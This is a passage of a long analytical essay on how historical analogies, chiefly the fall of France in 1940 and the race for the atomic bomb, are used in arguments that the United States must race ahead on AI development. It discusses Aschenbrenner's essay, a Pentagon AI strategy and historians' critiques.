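# Historical Analogies in Arguments for Racing Ahead on AI

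## How history is used to argue for speed

Historical analogies are a regular part of the debate over how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI). People who want their country to move as quickly as possible compare AI with earlier technologies and contests, such as Germany's victory over France in 1940, the American project to build the atomic bomb, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Gulf War of 1991, and the industrial revolutions. In the usual telling of each, the side that moved first or fastest won. Opponents of racing cite counter-analogies, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

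The comparisons are used to support the race argument, which holds that a country must develop or adopt advanced AI as fast as it can because a rival will otherwise get there first and dominate. The country is usually the United States and the rival China. A past case rarely bears on the whole argument, so it helps to start by separating the argument into its parts.

### The race argument

It has four premises.

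1. A rival is close behind, or soon will be.
2. The first to arrive gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that rivals can no longer resist or catch up.
3. Speed and concentration of effort decide who arrives first.
4. Losing is worse than the risks of haste.

The argument for speed depends on all of these premises. If the rival isn't close or isn't racing, there is no need to rush. If latecomers can copy the winner cheaply, finishing a year behind is tolerable. If something other than speed decides the outcome, rushing doesn't help. And if rushing could cause a disaster as bad as losing, it isn't worth the risk.

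The best-known worked example is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner released in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. He launched the essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, so he had a financial stake in the subject. He thought AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected AGI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. He called that last step an intelligence explosion. Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, objected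 that this timetable rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. The objection also bears on the argument for racing, because most of what Aschenbrenner says about winning and losing concerns superintelligence and would not apply to a merely useful technology.

He was more careful about how close China was than his reputation suggests. He rated Chinese models in 2024 as, at best, level with those of second-tier American laboratories. But he claimed that China had a clear path to catching up, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent for the money. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had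 built roughly as much new generating capacity as the whole United States has. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that stealing the algorithms would be trivial.

All of that concerns China's ability to race, not its willingness. On willingness, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", which he expected dramatic leaps in AI capability to bring about. By that reasoning, speeding up American AI development helps create the Chinese competition used to justify it.

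His case for a decisive advantage depends on superintelligence speeding up military research. He granted that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he argued that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give a country the kind of superiority the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and he thought it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. If the intelligence explosion went quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

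The premise about speed and concentration appears mostly in his proposals. He wanted the giant clusters built on American soil and the laboratories secured within a year or two. In the essay's fourth part, *The Project*, he also expected the state to step in, as it had with the bomb once enough scientists believed in it.

Aschenbrenner stressed that defeat in the race might be permanent, because a dictator with superintelligence could command an army and police force of perfectly obedient machines and so escape the coups and revolts that ended earlier tyrannies. But he regarded a neck-and-neck race through the intelligence explosion as the most dangerous situation of all. He wanted the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years so that it could use some of that time for safety, for example by stopping for six months to check its systems. A lead of two months would leave no time for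 this.

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a treaty with China to go slowly fanciful. When a few months' lead could be decisive, a party would gain too much by secretly starting a crash programme (a state project that spends heavily and tries several approaches at once to reach a technical goal as fast as possible). He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that neither could overturn the balance by cheating a little. He proposed making a deal with China later, when the United States was plainly about to win and could offer non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules. He therefore recommended hurrying now so that the United States could slow down at the critical moment. This is coherent, but it would be difficult for the people in charge, who would have to choose delay after building their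 lead by resisting it.

The official American version has less of this second half. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, so this is almost a pure statement of the premise about haste. The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to clear. *The Pentagon's new AI playbook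 treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, an article in The Decoder, reports that a later strategy for AI aboard warships and with Marine Corps units repeats this trade-off.

Hegseth and Aschenbrenner are arguing about somewhat different races. Aschenbrenner wrote about who invents superintelligence, while Hegseth wrote about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an army or an economy. Companies already sell most of the models Hegseth wants. Losing a month in fielding a commercial model matters much less than losing a month when superintelligence is close. Historical cases also differ in whether they concern invention or adoption, and a case about invention may be a bad guide to adoption.

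### How an analogy supports a premise

A historical analogy is an inference from a past case (the source) to a present one (the target). Because the two share some features, the reasoner concludes that the target will probably also have a further feature of the source, typically an outcome.

The inference depends on whether A and B had much to do with C. A difference between the cases undermines it only if the difference affects that connection. Bombs need uranium and AI models need chips, but that difference alone doesn't undermine the inference. A more relevant difference is that a thief can copy a finished model's files, whereas a country that steals a bomb design must still produce the uranium or plutonium. This is relevant to how long a lead will last.

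*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, is one of two standard books on how American foreign policy officials draw inferences from history. It grew out of a Harvard course the two taught to legislators, officials and military officers. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, their students knew surprisingly little history but cited it constantly, mostly to support decisions they already thought right. Neustadt and May advised officials to write down, before acting, what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume, and then to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one.

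Neustadt and May use Korea to show what the lists are for. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Harry Truman thought of the 1930s, when Germany, Italy and Japan had attacked other countries and outside powers had failed to stop them. None of his advisers questioned the comparison. Neustadt and May did not object to his sending troops, but they argued that the analogy, even if correct, supported only repelling the invader and restoring the border, which the League of Nations had failed to do in the 1930s. Truman sent the troops on into North Korea, China entered the war, and Chinese troops drove the Americans back. Similarly, a historical case that favours an early start on AI may not support skipping the tests.

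The first of their lists works well on Aschenbrenner's account of China, partly because he was candid about his evidence. In 2024 it was known that Chinese factories could make the chips he described. It was unclear how many they could make, which he called a critical open question. He presumed a Chinese crash effort, saying that the United States should "operate under the assumption" of one. That may be prudent planning, but a past race cannot establish that the presumption is true.

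Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the role of analogies in the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong's *Beware of Munich* (2021) argues that a leader who invokes an analogy gets answers to several questions at once: what kind of challenge this is, how high the stakes are, whether acting is right, what to do, and whether it will work. While deciding on Vietnam, Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich," referring to the 1938 conference at which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He was treating a civil war in South-East Asia as a test of whether to stop a conqueror early. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was no Munich, but did not change his mind.

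Khong also points out that the Munich story assumes that Hitler would have backed down, or that there would have been no world war, if Britain had been firmer. Nobody can check this, and many racing stories have the same gap. Someone who credits a victory to speed is making a claim about what would have happened if the winner had been slower, but seldom gives evidence for it. Khong also reports that specialists have found that historical analogies generally lead policymakers astray. This finding comes from case studies, which cover disasters more often than quiet successes, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often analogies fail.

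Listing differences doesn't guarantee honesty either. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a nine-page memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy for the American position, and found many differences and almost no likenesses. France had fought for a colony, with half a million men and an unstable government at home, while the United States was backing an independent country with a small commitment and a popular president. But Bundy used the France of 1954, which was on the edge of defeat. If he had used the France of 1950 or 1951, before the big commitment and the heavy losses, the likeness would have been uncomfortable. The choice of year can also decide the result when AI is compared to the atomic bomb, because the American monopoly was new in 1945 and ended in 1949.

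### Choosing a comparison

People choose what to compare AI with before they weigh the similarities, and that choice directs their attention to particular issues. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies used for AI and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. Officials who compare AI to nuclear weapons will think about proliferation and races between states. Those who call it the new electricity will think about its uses across industry and who gains or loses. A comparison with pollution leads to worries about the quality of information online. Advocates of speed draw on a handful of the 55, and an official who starts with the nuclear comparison is already thinking about a race before looking at any evidence about China.

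Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which the choice of metaphor shifted people's views on how to respond to crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Even in the second group, a majority still preferred law and order.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suited to a purpose. This seems right for a metaphor that directs attention. But the analogies in the race argument also include a prediction that can be wrong, for instance that whoever develops a technology first will stay ahead.

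### Evidence and rallying cries

Speakers also use the past for different purposes. They may offer an analogy as evidence that something that happened before under similar conditions is likely to happen again, or they may use it to rally support by making an audience feel urgency and agree to pay. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, thinks people usually declare an "arms race" for the second purpose, whether to press for more spending, attack whoever is in office or win support for measures against a perceived danger. Hegseth's strategy is at least partly meant to rally support. He cites no past war as evidence, but he tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

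One way to tell whether a historical case is offered as evidence or to rally support is to ask what would follow if the history were false. Someone who offered it as evidence should become less confident, while someone who used it to rally support would still have whatever other reasons they had. Aschenbrenner does both. He calls the Gulf War a "helpful illustration" of what a technological lead can do, but he expects such a lead because of his forecasts about automated research, so much of his case would survive if he were wrong about Iraq. When he discusses rules against proliferation, he uses history as evidence, saying that American leadership with nuclear weapons is "the only path that's been shown to work", so that argument depends on the history being right.

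Scholars also use history in ways that don't require the cases to be closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Hatz argues that researchers often take concepts from the nuclear literature, warnings about what failed, or proof that governments once seriously discussed radical proposals, rather than a policy to copy. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of the research against the many critics who dismiss such comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, and a bomb is a weapon. But it gives little support to the race argument, which depends on the past outcome repeating itself.

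### The four questions

Whether it will repeat depends on what actually happened in the source case, and four questions bring that out.

- **Was the rival really racing?** This tests the premise that a rival is close. People at the time often had to guess. Historians who can read the rival's records can compare the guess with the facts, and a race that one side imagined is weak support for starting another.
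- **Did speed bring the success?** This tests the premise that speed and concentration decide who is first. The winner may have owed more to training, luck, greater resources or an opponent's blunders.
- **Did being first bring a lasting advantage?** This tests the premise of a decisive advantage. The danger to a leader is the fast follower, a rival that copies an innovation soon after seeing it work and skips the leader's dead ends.
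- **What did haste cost?** This tests the premise that losing is worse than the risks of haste, but only one side of it. Historians can count accidents, waste and bad decisions. How bad defeat would have been is a guess about events that never happened, as with Munich.

A single historical case can support the argument for speed on one question and weaken it on another. For example, a rival may really have been racing but still have caught up within a few years. The same questions apply to counter-analogies. The missile gap was a false alarm about one rival, so it doesn't show whether the next alarm will be false too.

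## Blitzkrieg and the fall of France in 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. German tanks reached the English Channel ten days later, and on 22 June France signed an armistice. In the First World War the German army had tried for four years to break the French front and failed. The popular explanation for the difference is blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", in which massed tanks and aircraft break through at one point and race into the enemy's rear before the defenders can respond. The case appeals to people who want AI adopted quickly, because France and Britain were rich countries with modern weapons and still lost the campaign.

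### How people apply 1940 to AI

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, used the blitzkrieg analogy to promote the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy that relied on AI and autonomous systems to keep American forces ahead of Russia's and China's. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* reports that in May 2016 he compared the moment to the years between the world wars. He said everyone then had radios and aircraft, "but only the Germans put everything together into an operational concept called Blitzkrieg". He also said the department did not think it had much time.

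That September he told an Air Force audience more bluntly that "who gets the technology to field faster doesn't matter" unless the force can use it effectively, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force Leading Way To 3rd Offset*. He said victory would go to whoever combined the technologies in a new way of operating and then trained for it, and he thought the United States had a big advantage there.

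Michèle Flournoy, who served in the Pentagon under Presidents Clinton and Obama, told a story on a Financial Times podcast about how the Germans developed blitzkrieg. The blog post *AI, the tank and the ‘blitzkrieg’ concept* retells it. Britain fielded tanks in the First World War to little effect. The Germans later put some younger officers in a room and gave them three rules: use the tank, break current doctrine, and win. Flournoy wanted the American armed forces to do similar work on how to face China.

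A later Breaking Defense article on Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, instead attributes Germany's victory in 1940 to quicker decisions. The French had more tanks, and mostly better-armed ones, but German commanders observed, decided and acted faster, until French orders were out of date before anyone could carry them out. The article describes AI as today's equivalent because it could do in moments the staff work that now takes hours or days. Groen himself used a different comparison, the cavalry of 1914 charging machine guns, to argue for the need to "act and act now".

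People still use this reasoning, sometimes without the word blitzkrieg. The Cipher Brief (2026) puts the American lead over open Chinese models at roughly three to seven months and calls it militarily meaningless, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the magazine that such a lead can vanish if the other side is better at turning AI into "operational tempo". In April 2026 a letter in The Guardian discussed *Strange Defeat*, which the historian Marc Bloch wrote in 1940 after serving as a French staff officer. Bloch blamed France's defeat above all on commanders who could not think at the pace of the new war.

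These speakers mix three claims. The first, about technology, is that the side with the new machines wins. The second, about organisation, is that everyone may have the machines, and whoever learns to combine them wins. The third, about speed, can refer to an army that decides and moves before the enemy reacts or to a government that buys and fields equipment early. Pete Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models concerned speed in procurement, while Groen was mostly talking about speed in battle.

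### Tanks, aircraft and horses

The claim about technology is the easiest to check, and it is wrong. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks, more than half of them light models armed with machine guns or a small cannon. France and its allies had about 4,200. The two sides were closer in divisions, with roughly 135 German and 150 Allied.

Adam Tooze, an economic historian, calls the story of a new, mechanised form of warfare "a complete myth" in *Germany's new form of war*, an interview with Laurence Rees. He says Germany had only a bare superiority in the air, and achieved this largely by taking the enormous risk of committing its whole air force to the first assault.

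Only ten of the German army's divisions were armoured, and a handful more were motorised. The rest relied on horses and railways, and most soldiers walked. Tuck (2023), a specialist in land warfare at King's College London, notes that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First. The British force in France, by contrast, was fully motorised. According to Tooze, the Germans who reached Dunkirk were astonished at how many trucks the British had left by the roadside.

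The one German technical advantage that mattered was in radio, which was neither new nor secret. The Germans installed sets in every vehicle they could, while most French tank commanders used signal flags. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and military historian, found that the German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French, according to HistoryNet's review of his book *The Blitzkrieg Legend*. This supports Work's version of the analogy, because both sides could buy radios but only the Germans had spent years learning to run an army with them.

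### From the plan to the Channel

Frieser's book, published in German in 1995 and in English in 2005, is the most influential modern account of the campaign. He first accepted that Germany had planned a blitzkrieg from the start, as almost all of the roughly 1,500 books and essays he had read maintained. In his preface, which the forum post *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl-Heinz Frieser* reproduces, he says that several years in the German military archives changed his mind. The files, which ranged from the high command down to small units at the decisive points, showed that the campaign went quite differently from its plan.

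The German army had not thought an offensive in the west could succeed and had no plan for one until Hitler demanded it in the autumn of 1939. The staff then reluctantly drafted a push through Belgium, much like the one that had failed in 1914. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying papers from this plan came down in Belgium, so the French might know what to expect. Erich von Manstein, a staff officer, had been pressing for a riskier idea that the high command had repeatedly turned down. In February he put it to Hitler in person, and Hitler liked it.

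Under Manstein's plan, an attack in the north would draw the best French and British troops forward into Belgium. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions would go through the Ardennes, whose wooded hills and narrow roads the French thought unsuitable for tanks. They would then cross the Meuse and drive to the Channel behind the Allied armies. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Frieser argues that the outcome was far from inevitable, that even a decent Allied performance should have stopped the attack, and that many German generals had good reason to expect a disaster. He regards the plan as a desperate gamble by a country that had stumbled into a war with Britain and France and had no strategy for winning it.

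The Allies had chances to stop the German advance. For days the German columns sat in long traffic jams on the few roads through the Ardennes, and Allied aircraft hardly attacked them. The leading troops reached the Meuse at Sedan on the evening of 12 May. The next day, after hours of bombing, infantry and engineers paddled across in rubber boats and took the far bank. The first tanks crossed by pontoon bridge only on the morning of 14 May. Tooze points out that the Germans used infantry and artillery in a quite conventional way, though with unusual energy.

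The French had tanks nearby for a counterattack, but their commander, General Jean Flavigny, had orders both to seal off the German bridgehead with a defensive line and to attack towards Sedan as soon as possible. Frieser (2015), in *The war in the West, 1939–1940*, calls these orders self-contradictory, since tanks spread out to defend a line cannot also mass for an attack. According to New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, the military historian Lloyd Clark believes the French could have seriously disrupted or even halted the advance on several occasions if they had concentrated their tanks.

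Heinz Guderian, whose corps had crossed at Sedan, broke out of the bridgehead and turned west without waiting for the rest of the army to catch up. He did this on his own initiative and against the instructions of Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff. Frieser thinks this breakout decided the campaign. On 17 May Guderian's superiors ordered him to halt because they feared a French attack on his long open flank. He got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to keep going. On the night of 16 May, Erwin Rommel, commanding another armoured division, had switched off his radios so that nobody could recall him and driven through a French motorised division parked along the road. HistoryNet reports that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French units usually took two or three days.

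On 24 May Hitler confirmed an order halting the tanks outside Dunkirk. It stood for about two days and helped some 338,000 British and French soldiers escape by sea. Frieser blames Hitler. The reviewer finds this too kind to the generals, who also made plenty of mistakes. Either way, the German leadership repeatedly tried to slow the advance and evidently did not trust the method that people now credit it with designing.

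Germans rarely used the word blitzkrieg before the 1940 campaign, and never as the name of a doctrine. War on the Rocks notes that scholars still disagree about where the word originated. The victory had surprised both sides, and people began using the word to explain it, foreigners first. Swiss newspapers were already attributing the victory to a new technology in the summer of 1940. After the war, Guderian's memoir and several popular histories presented the campaign as the result of deliberate design, an account that the Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* dismisses as bogus.

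### How much the Germans improvised

Readers of Frieser sometimes conclude that the Germans simply got lucky. That goes too far, and the word "improvised" needs some care.

The word "improvised" fits Germany's strategy and its economy. An older theory held that Hitler had built a "blitzkrieg economy" designed for short wars. Frieser calls this a fiction, and German spending decisions support him. According to Tooze, the army's 1936 plan gave a larger share of military spending to fixed defences than to mobile armoured units. In December 1939, while Germany was preparing to attack France, Hitler asked industry to triple ammunition production within six months, rather than to build more tanks, because he remembered the shell shortage of 1914 and expected another war of attrition. The word also fits the pace of the advance after Sedan, which nobody had calculated beforehand.

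It does not apply to the army's way of fighting. The German field manual of 1933, *Truppenführung*, told officers to act on their own judgement when circumstances changed and to make the different arms work together. The manual drew on a tradition, dating back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, of giving a subordinate a task and letting him choose the method. The historian Robert Citino sees 1940 as the revival of this old style of aggressive, mobile war with new equipment. Another historian, Williamson Murray, also traces blitzkrieg to a long German study of earlier wars, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Even the crossing at Sedan followed a war game that Guderian had played out some weeks before.

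Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, a polemic against Frieser, emphasizes this point. It argues that Guderian was doing what the army had trained him to do when he disobeyed Halder, and that luck probably doesn't explain events that favoured one side so consistently. It also cites a memorandum of October 1939 in which Hitler called for speed and for massed tank attacks at weak points. The article is more sympathetic to Hitler's judgement than most historians would accept, and the memorandum shows what he hoped for, while his ammunition programme is better evidence of what he expected. But the point about training is sound. Even HistoryNet's reviewer, who admires Frieser's account, remarks that the fast, daring campaign it describes, which bewildered its victims, sounds rather like blitzkrieg.

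Germany spent about twenty years improving its personnel, training and command. It drew up the plan for attacking France in a few months, and that plan was a gamble that could easily have failed. People who cite 1940 to argue for acting quickly are relying mainly on the gamble. The example better supports an argument for training and reorganisation, but reorganisation of that kind is slow.

### The invasion of the Soviet Union

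The Germans had no settled belief in blitzkrieg in 1940, but by 1941 they did, and they relied on it when they invaded the Soviet Union. They first roughly doubled the number of armoured divisions, largely by cutting the number of tanks in each. On 22 June they attacked with more than three million soldiers, planning to destroy most of the Red Army near the frontier and win in a single short campaign. The army took huge numbers of prisoners but ran out of strength outside Moscow in December, leaving Germany in the long war its generals had always feared.

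The victory in France was only one reason for this overconfidence. Nazi racial ideas and the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 contributed too. But the victory in France also weakened internal opposition. The general staff had stalled on attacking in the west in 1939, and Hitler had overruled it and been proved right, so its later doubts counted for much less. HistoryNet's reviewer observes that the idea of blitzkrieg eventually kept even the Germans from seeing what had happened in 1940.

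German planners drew a bad analogy when they inferred that a deep armoured thrust would bring down the Soviet Union because one had brought down France. The thrust of 1940 had only about 250 kilometres to go from Sedan before it reached the sea and trapped the Allied armies against it. In the Soviet Union, there was no such barrier. Some encircled troops escaped, German supply lines grew longer with every success, and the Soviet state had room to retreat and time to raise new armies. The difference in distance undermined the analogy because it affected whether a breakthrough would lead to collapse.

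### When innovation weakens an army

Advocates of rapid adoption usually treat the French and British armies of 1940 as conservative organisations that failed to innovate. In the conference paper *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues instead that the British army innovated more radically than the German one, and that this made it worse at fighting.

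Kuo begins by noting that scholars of military innovation have mostly studied changes that worked. Some even define innovation as change that improves performance, which rules out harmful innovation by definition. Kuo defines it more neutrally as the creation of a new capability, meaning an established way of organising, equipping and using forces. Building a new capability usually requires cutting an old one, so an innovation helps only if it creates more fighting power than it destroys, and nobody knows the right balance beforehand.

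He argues that harm is most likely when an armed service's commitments are growing while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Its officers fear that they can no longer do their job with existing methods, so they become receptive to radical proposals that promise to do more with less, interpret thin evidence generously, and spend little time on criticism that would normally slow them down. When a service faces only one of the two pressures, which he calls an "undermatch", it can test new ideas for longer and keep more of its old methods.

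Britain faced a wicked mismatch after 1918. The army had to police an empire covering a quarter of the globe and guarantee borders in Europe, but it shrank from 3.5 million men at the Armistice to 350,000 two years later. From 1919 the cabinet told it to assume no great war for ten years. Tank enthusiasts such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart offered a solution. They argued that forces made up almost entirely of tanks would move so fast that they would hardly need infantry or artillery, and would also cost less.

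The idea did badly in the army's tests. In 1927 its Experimental Mechanized Force, the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade, had to seize some high ground, but an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The next year the same division, with some added tanks, cavalry and guns, fought a reinforced version of the force to a stalemate. In 1934 infantry with mines and anti-tank guns blocked a mobile force's retreat and defeated it.

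None of this changed the army's direction. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, because the flags representing them in exercises cost far less than real guns. Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. By the outbreak of war, the British armoured division had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

Germany faced a less severe problem. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, but the army had only one main task and expected the state to rearm. It considered two radical ideas, a small professional strike force and a guerrilla "people's war", but rejected both, the second after it failed in exercises. By 1932 the army had settled on using tanks together with infantry, artillery and engineers, and so kept most of what it had learned in 1918. Flournoy's young officers supposedly had orders to break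 current doctrine, but the British tank enthusiasts came much closer to doing that than the Germans did.

Kuo compares the two approaches in the North African desert between February 1941, when German armoured forces began to arrive, and November 1942, when American troops landed. He chose this war because the British should have won it. They began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery, their tanks were at least comparable to the enemy's, and the open desert was the terrain tank enthusiasts had hoped for. He leaves out France in 1940, where British tanks played only a small part.

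For the first sixteen months the British suffered mostly defeats, and even their successes brought heavy losses. Rommel drew their tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but tank units had not trained to work with it. The infantry had come to depend on tanks for protection and was often reluctant to move without them.

British results improved from July 1942, as commanders returned to older methods. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein that October, Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together in the style of 1918. The battle lasted 12 days and caused 13,110 casualties, close to his prediction of 10 to 12 days and about 13,000 casualties.

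Kuo argues that Rommel's talent cannot by itself explain why British results changed, because Rommel commanded the other side for most of this time. Kuo also argues against blaming the failures on a lack of money or a conservative army culture, since Germany had even less experience with tanks and did better, and most senior British officers supported mechanisation.

The argument is persuasive about British doctrine but weaker as a general theory. Kuo acknowledges that the German case can only illustrate what may happen without a wicked mismatch, so the argument rests on one direct test. Montgomery also had a larger advantage in equipment than his predecessors, including new American tanks, and the effect of that advantage is hard to separate from the effect of his change in methods. The British case does show that an army can adopt a new technology early and enthusiastically and become weaker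 as a result. Kuo was still writing a book on the subject when he joined George Mason University in 2025, according to the university's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025).

### What carries over to AI

The first of the four questions is whether the rival was really racing. Germany was rearming, but it was preparing for a long war like the last one, and nobody was racing to perfect blitzkrieg. By August 1939 Britain was building more tanks each month than Germany. The Allies failed because they used what they had badly, and a faster arms programme would not obviously have fixed that.

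Speed clearly helped bring Germany success in battle. If AI lets one side's commanders understand a situation and act within minutes while the other side needs days, 1940 is a fair warning of what could follow. But the German advantage depended on officers who had permission to act without asking. Faster information does little for an army whose officers must still wait for approval, and it may even tempt headquarters to make more decisions centrally. The case also doesn't show that buying equipment sooner helps, since Britain had invented the tank and France had more tanks than Germany.

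This limits which arguments for racing can use the case. The armies of 1940 had roughly the same machines, so the case concerns diffusion and has very little bearing on Aschenbrenner's fear that a rival will invent superintelligence first. It is more relevant to the Pentagon's current problem, which Estes described to The Cipher Brief as the distance "between prototype and trusted operational use". On this view, the United States could lose its lead in models and still use them better than its rivals, or keep its lead and use them poorly.

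By Work's own account, being first did not bring Germany a lasting advantage. In the same talk in which he praised the Germans, he said the other powers were fast followers. "By 1944 we were out Blitzkrieging the Germans," Defense One quotes him as saying. Germany's new way of fighting gave it perhaps two years of superiority, and its enemies could learn the method by watching it. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes this "catch-up" as a central element of military affairs for millennia.

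Supporters of racing can fairly reply that France never got the chance to catch up. A country can be a fast follower only if it survives the first attack. Britain had the Channel, the Soviet Union had room to retreat, and the United States had an ocean and was not yet in the war. France had a land border with Germany and lost in six weeks. The comparison therefore depends on whether a rival with better military AI could inflict a similarly decisive defeat on the United States before it had time to adapt. Two oceans and a nuclear arsenal put the United States much closer to Britain's position than to France's. The argument for urgency is stronger for Taiwan and for American forces stationed near China, which are more exposed.

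Germany's gamble in 1940 succeeded and encouraged a far worse one in 1941. The British case is closer to present policy, though it does not match exactly. Kuo's theory applies when resources shrink as commitments grow. He argued in 2021 that American forces were overstretched and had less to spend than the headline budget suggested, but military AI itself is not short of money. The more direct parallel is with testing, where Hegseth wants officials to remove obstacles. Some of these may be pointless paperwork. But the British exercises of 1927 to 1934 revealed the weakness of all-tank forces years before the desert war, and the army's mistake was to explain the results away. If it had skipped the exercises to save time, it would have had no warning.

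## The race with Germany for the atomic bomb

The race for the atomic bomb is a closer match than blitzkrieg for Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. Both sides had tanks in 1940, but nobody had an atomic bomb, and scientists feared what would happen if Germany built one first. By the summer of 1942, however, Germany had decided against a full bomb programme, and the Manhattan Project, the American crash programme to build the bomb, formally began only that August. This complicates what looks like the easiest race to defend, since the rival was Hitler and the Americans won.

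### The fear of a German bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden, explained the result with her nephew Otto Frisch. Each split, or fission, releases energy and further neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that an uncontrolled chain reaction might power a weapon.

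In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, two physicists who had left Germany because of the Nazis, wrote to President Roosevelt asking the government to investigate the possibility of an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that Roosevelt set up a small exploratory committee, which achieved little until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. The letter's immediate result was therefore much smaller than the Manhattan Project, which people often credit it with starting.

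Those calculations began with Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then refugees in Birmingham. In March 1940 they worked out, apparently in a few days, that a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode without any material to slow its neutrons. Uranium-235 is the lighter form of uranium and makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. A British committee code-named MAUD developed the idea and reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would be enough and a bomb could be ready in about two years. The online history *The Manhattan Project* treats this report as the turning point for the American effort, and also as a sobering reminder of how early the Germans had started, since they had set aside much of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research in 1940. The German work became more frightening as the bomb came to look more feasible, because physicists in Berlin could presumably make the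 same calculations.

Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October. Leading scientists warned him that Germany might be as much as two years ahead (Quinn, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, 2014). Mark Walker, a historian who has spent his career studying the German project, argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that without this fear there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

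### What Germany did

The fear had a real basis. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took over uranium research in September 1939, after several scientists wrote to it about the military possibilities. Over the next two years a few dozen scientists tried to separate uranium-235 and built model reactors. They also knew of a second route to a bomb, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of the project's leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, recognised in 1940. A working reactor turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which is also explosive and is easier to extract.

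Walker explains in *Nazis and the Bomb* that as long as German armies were winning, nobody thought they needed a wonder weapon. In the winter of 1941–42, after the Soviet army counterattacked outside Moscow and the United States entered the war, German Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when they could deliver one. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would need enormous resources and could not be built soon. The army decided to let the research continue in laboratories but not to build factories for it, and handed the work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, also concluded that a bomb was not worth attempting.

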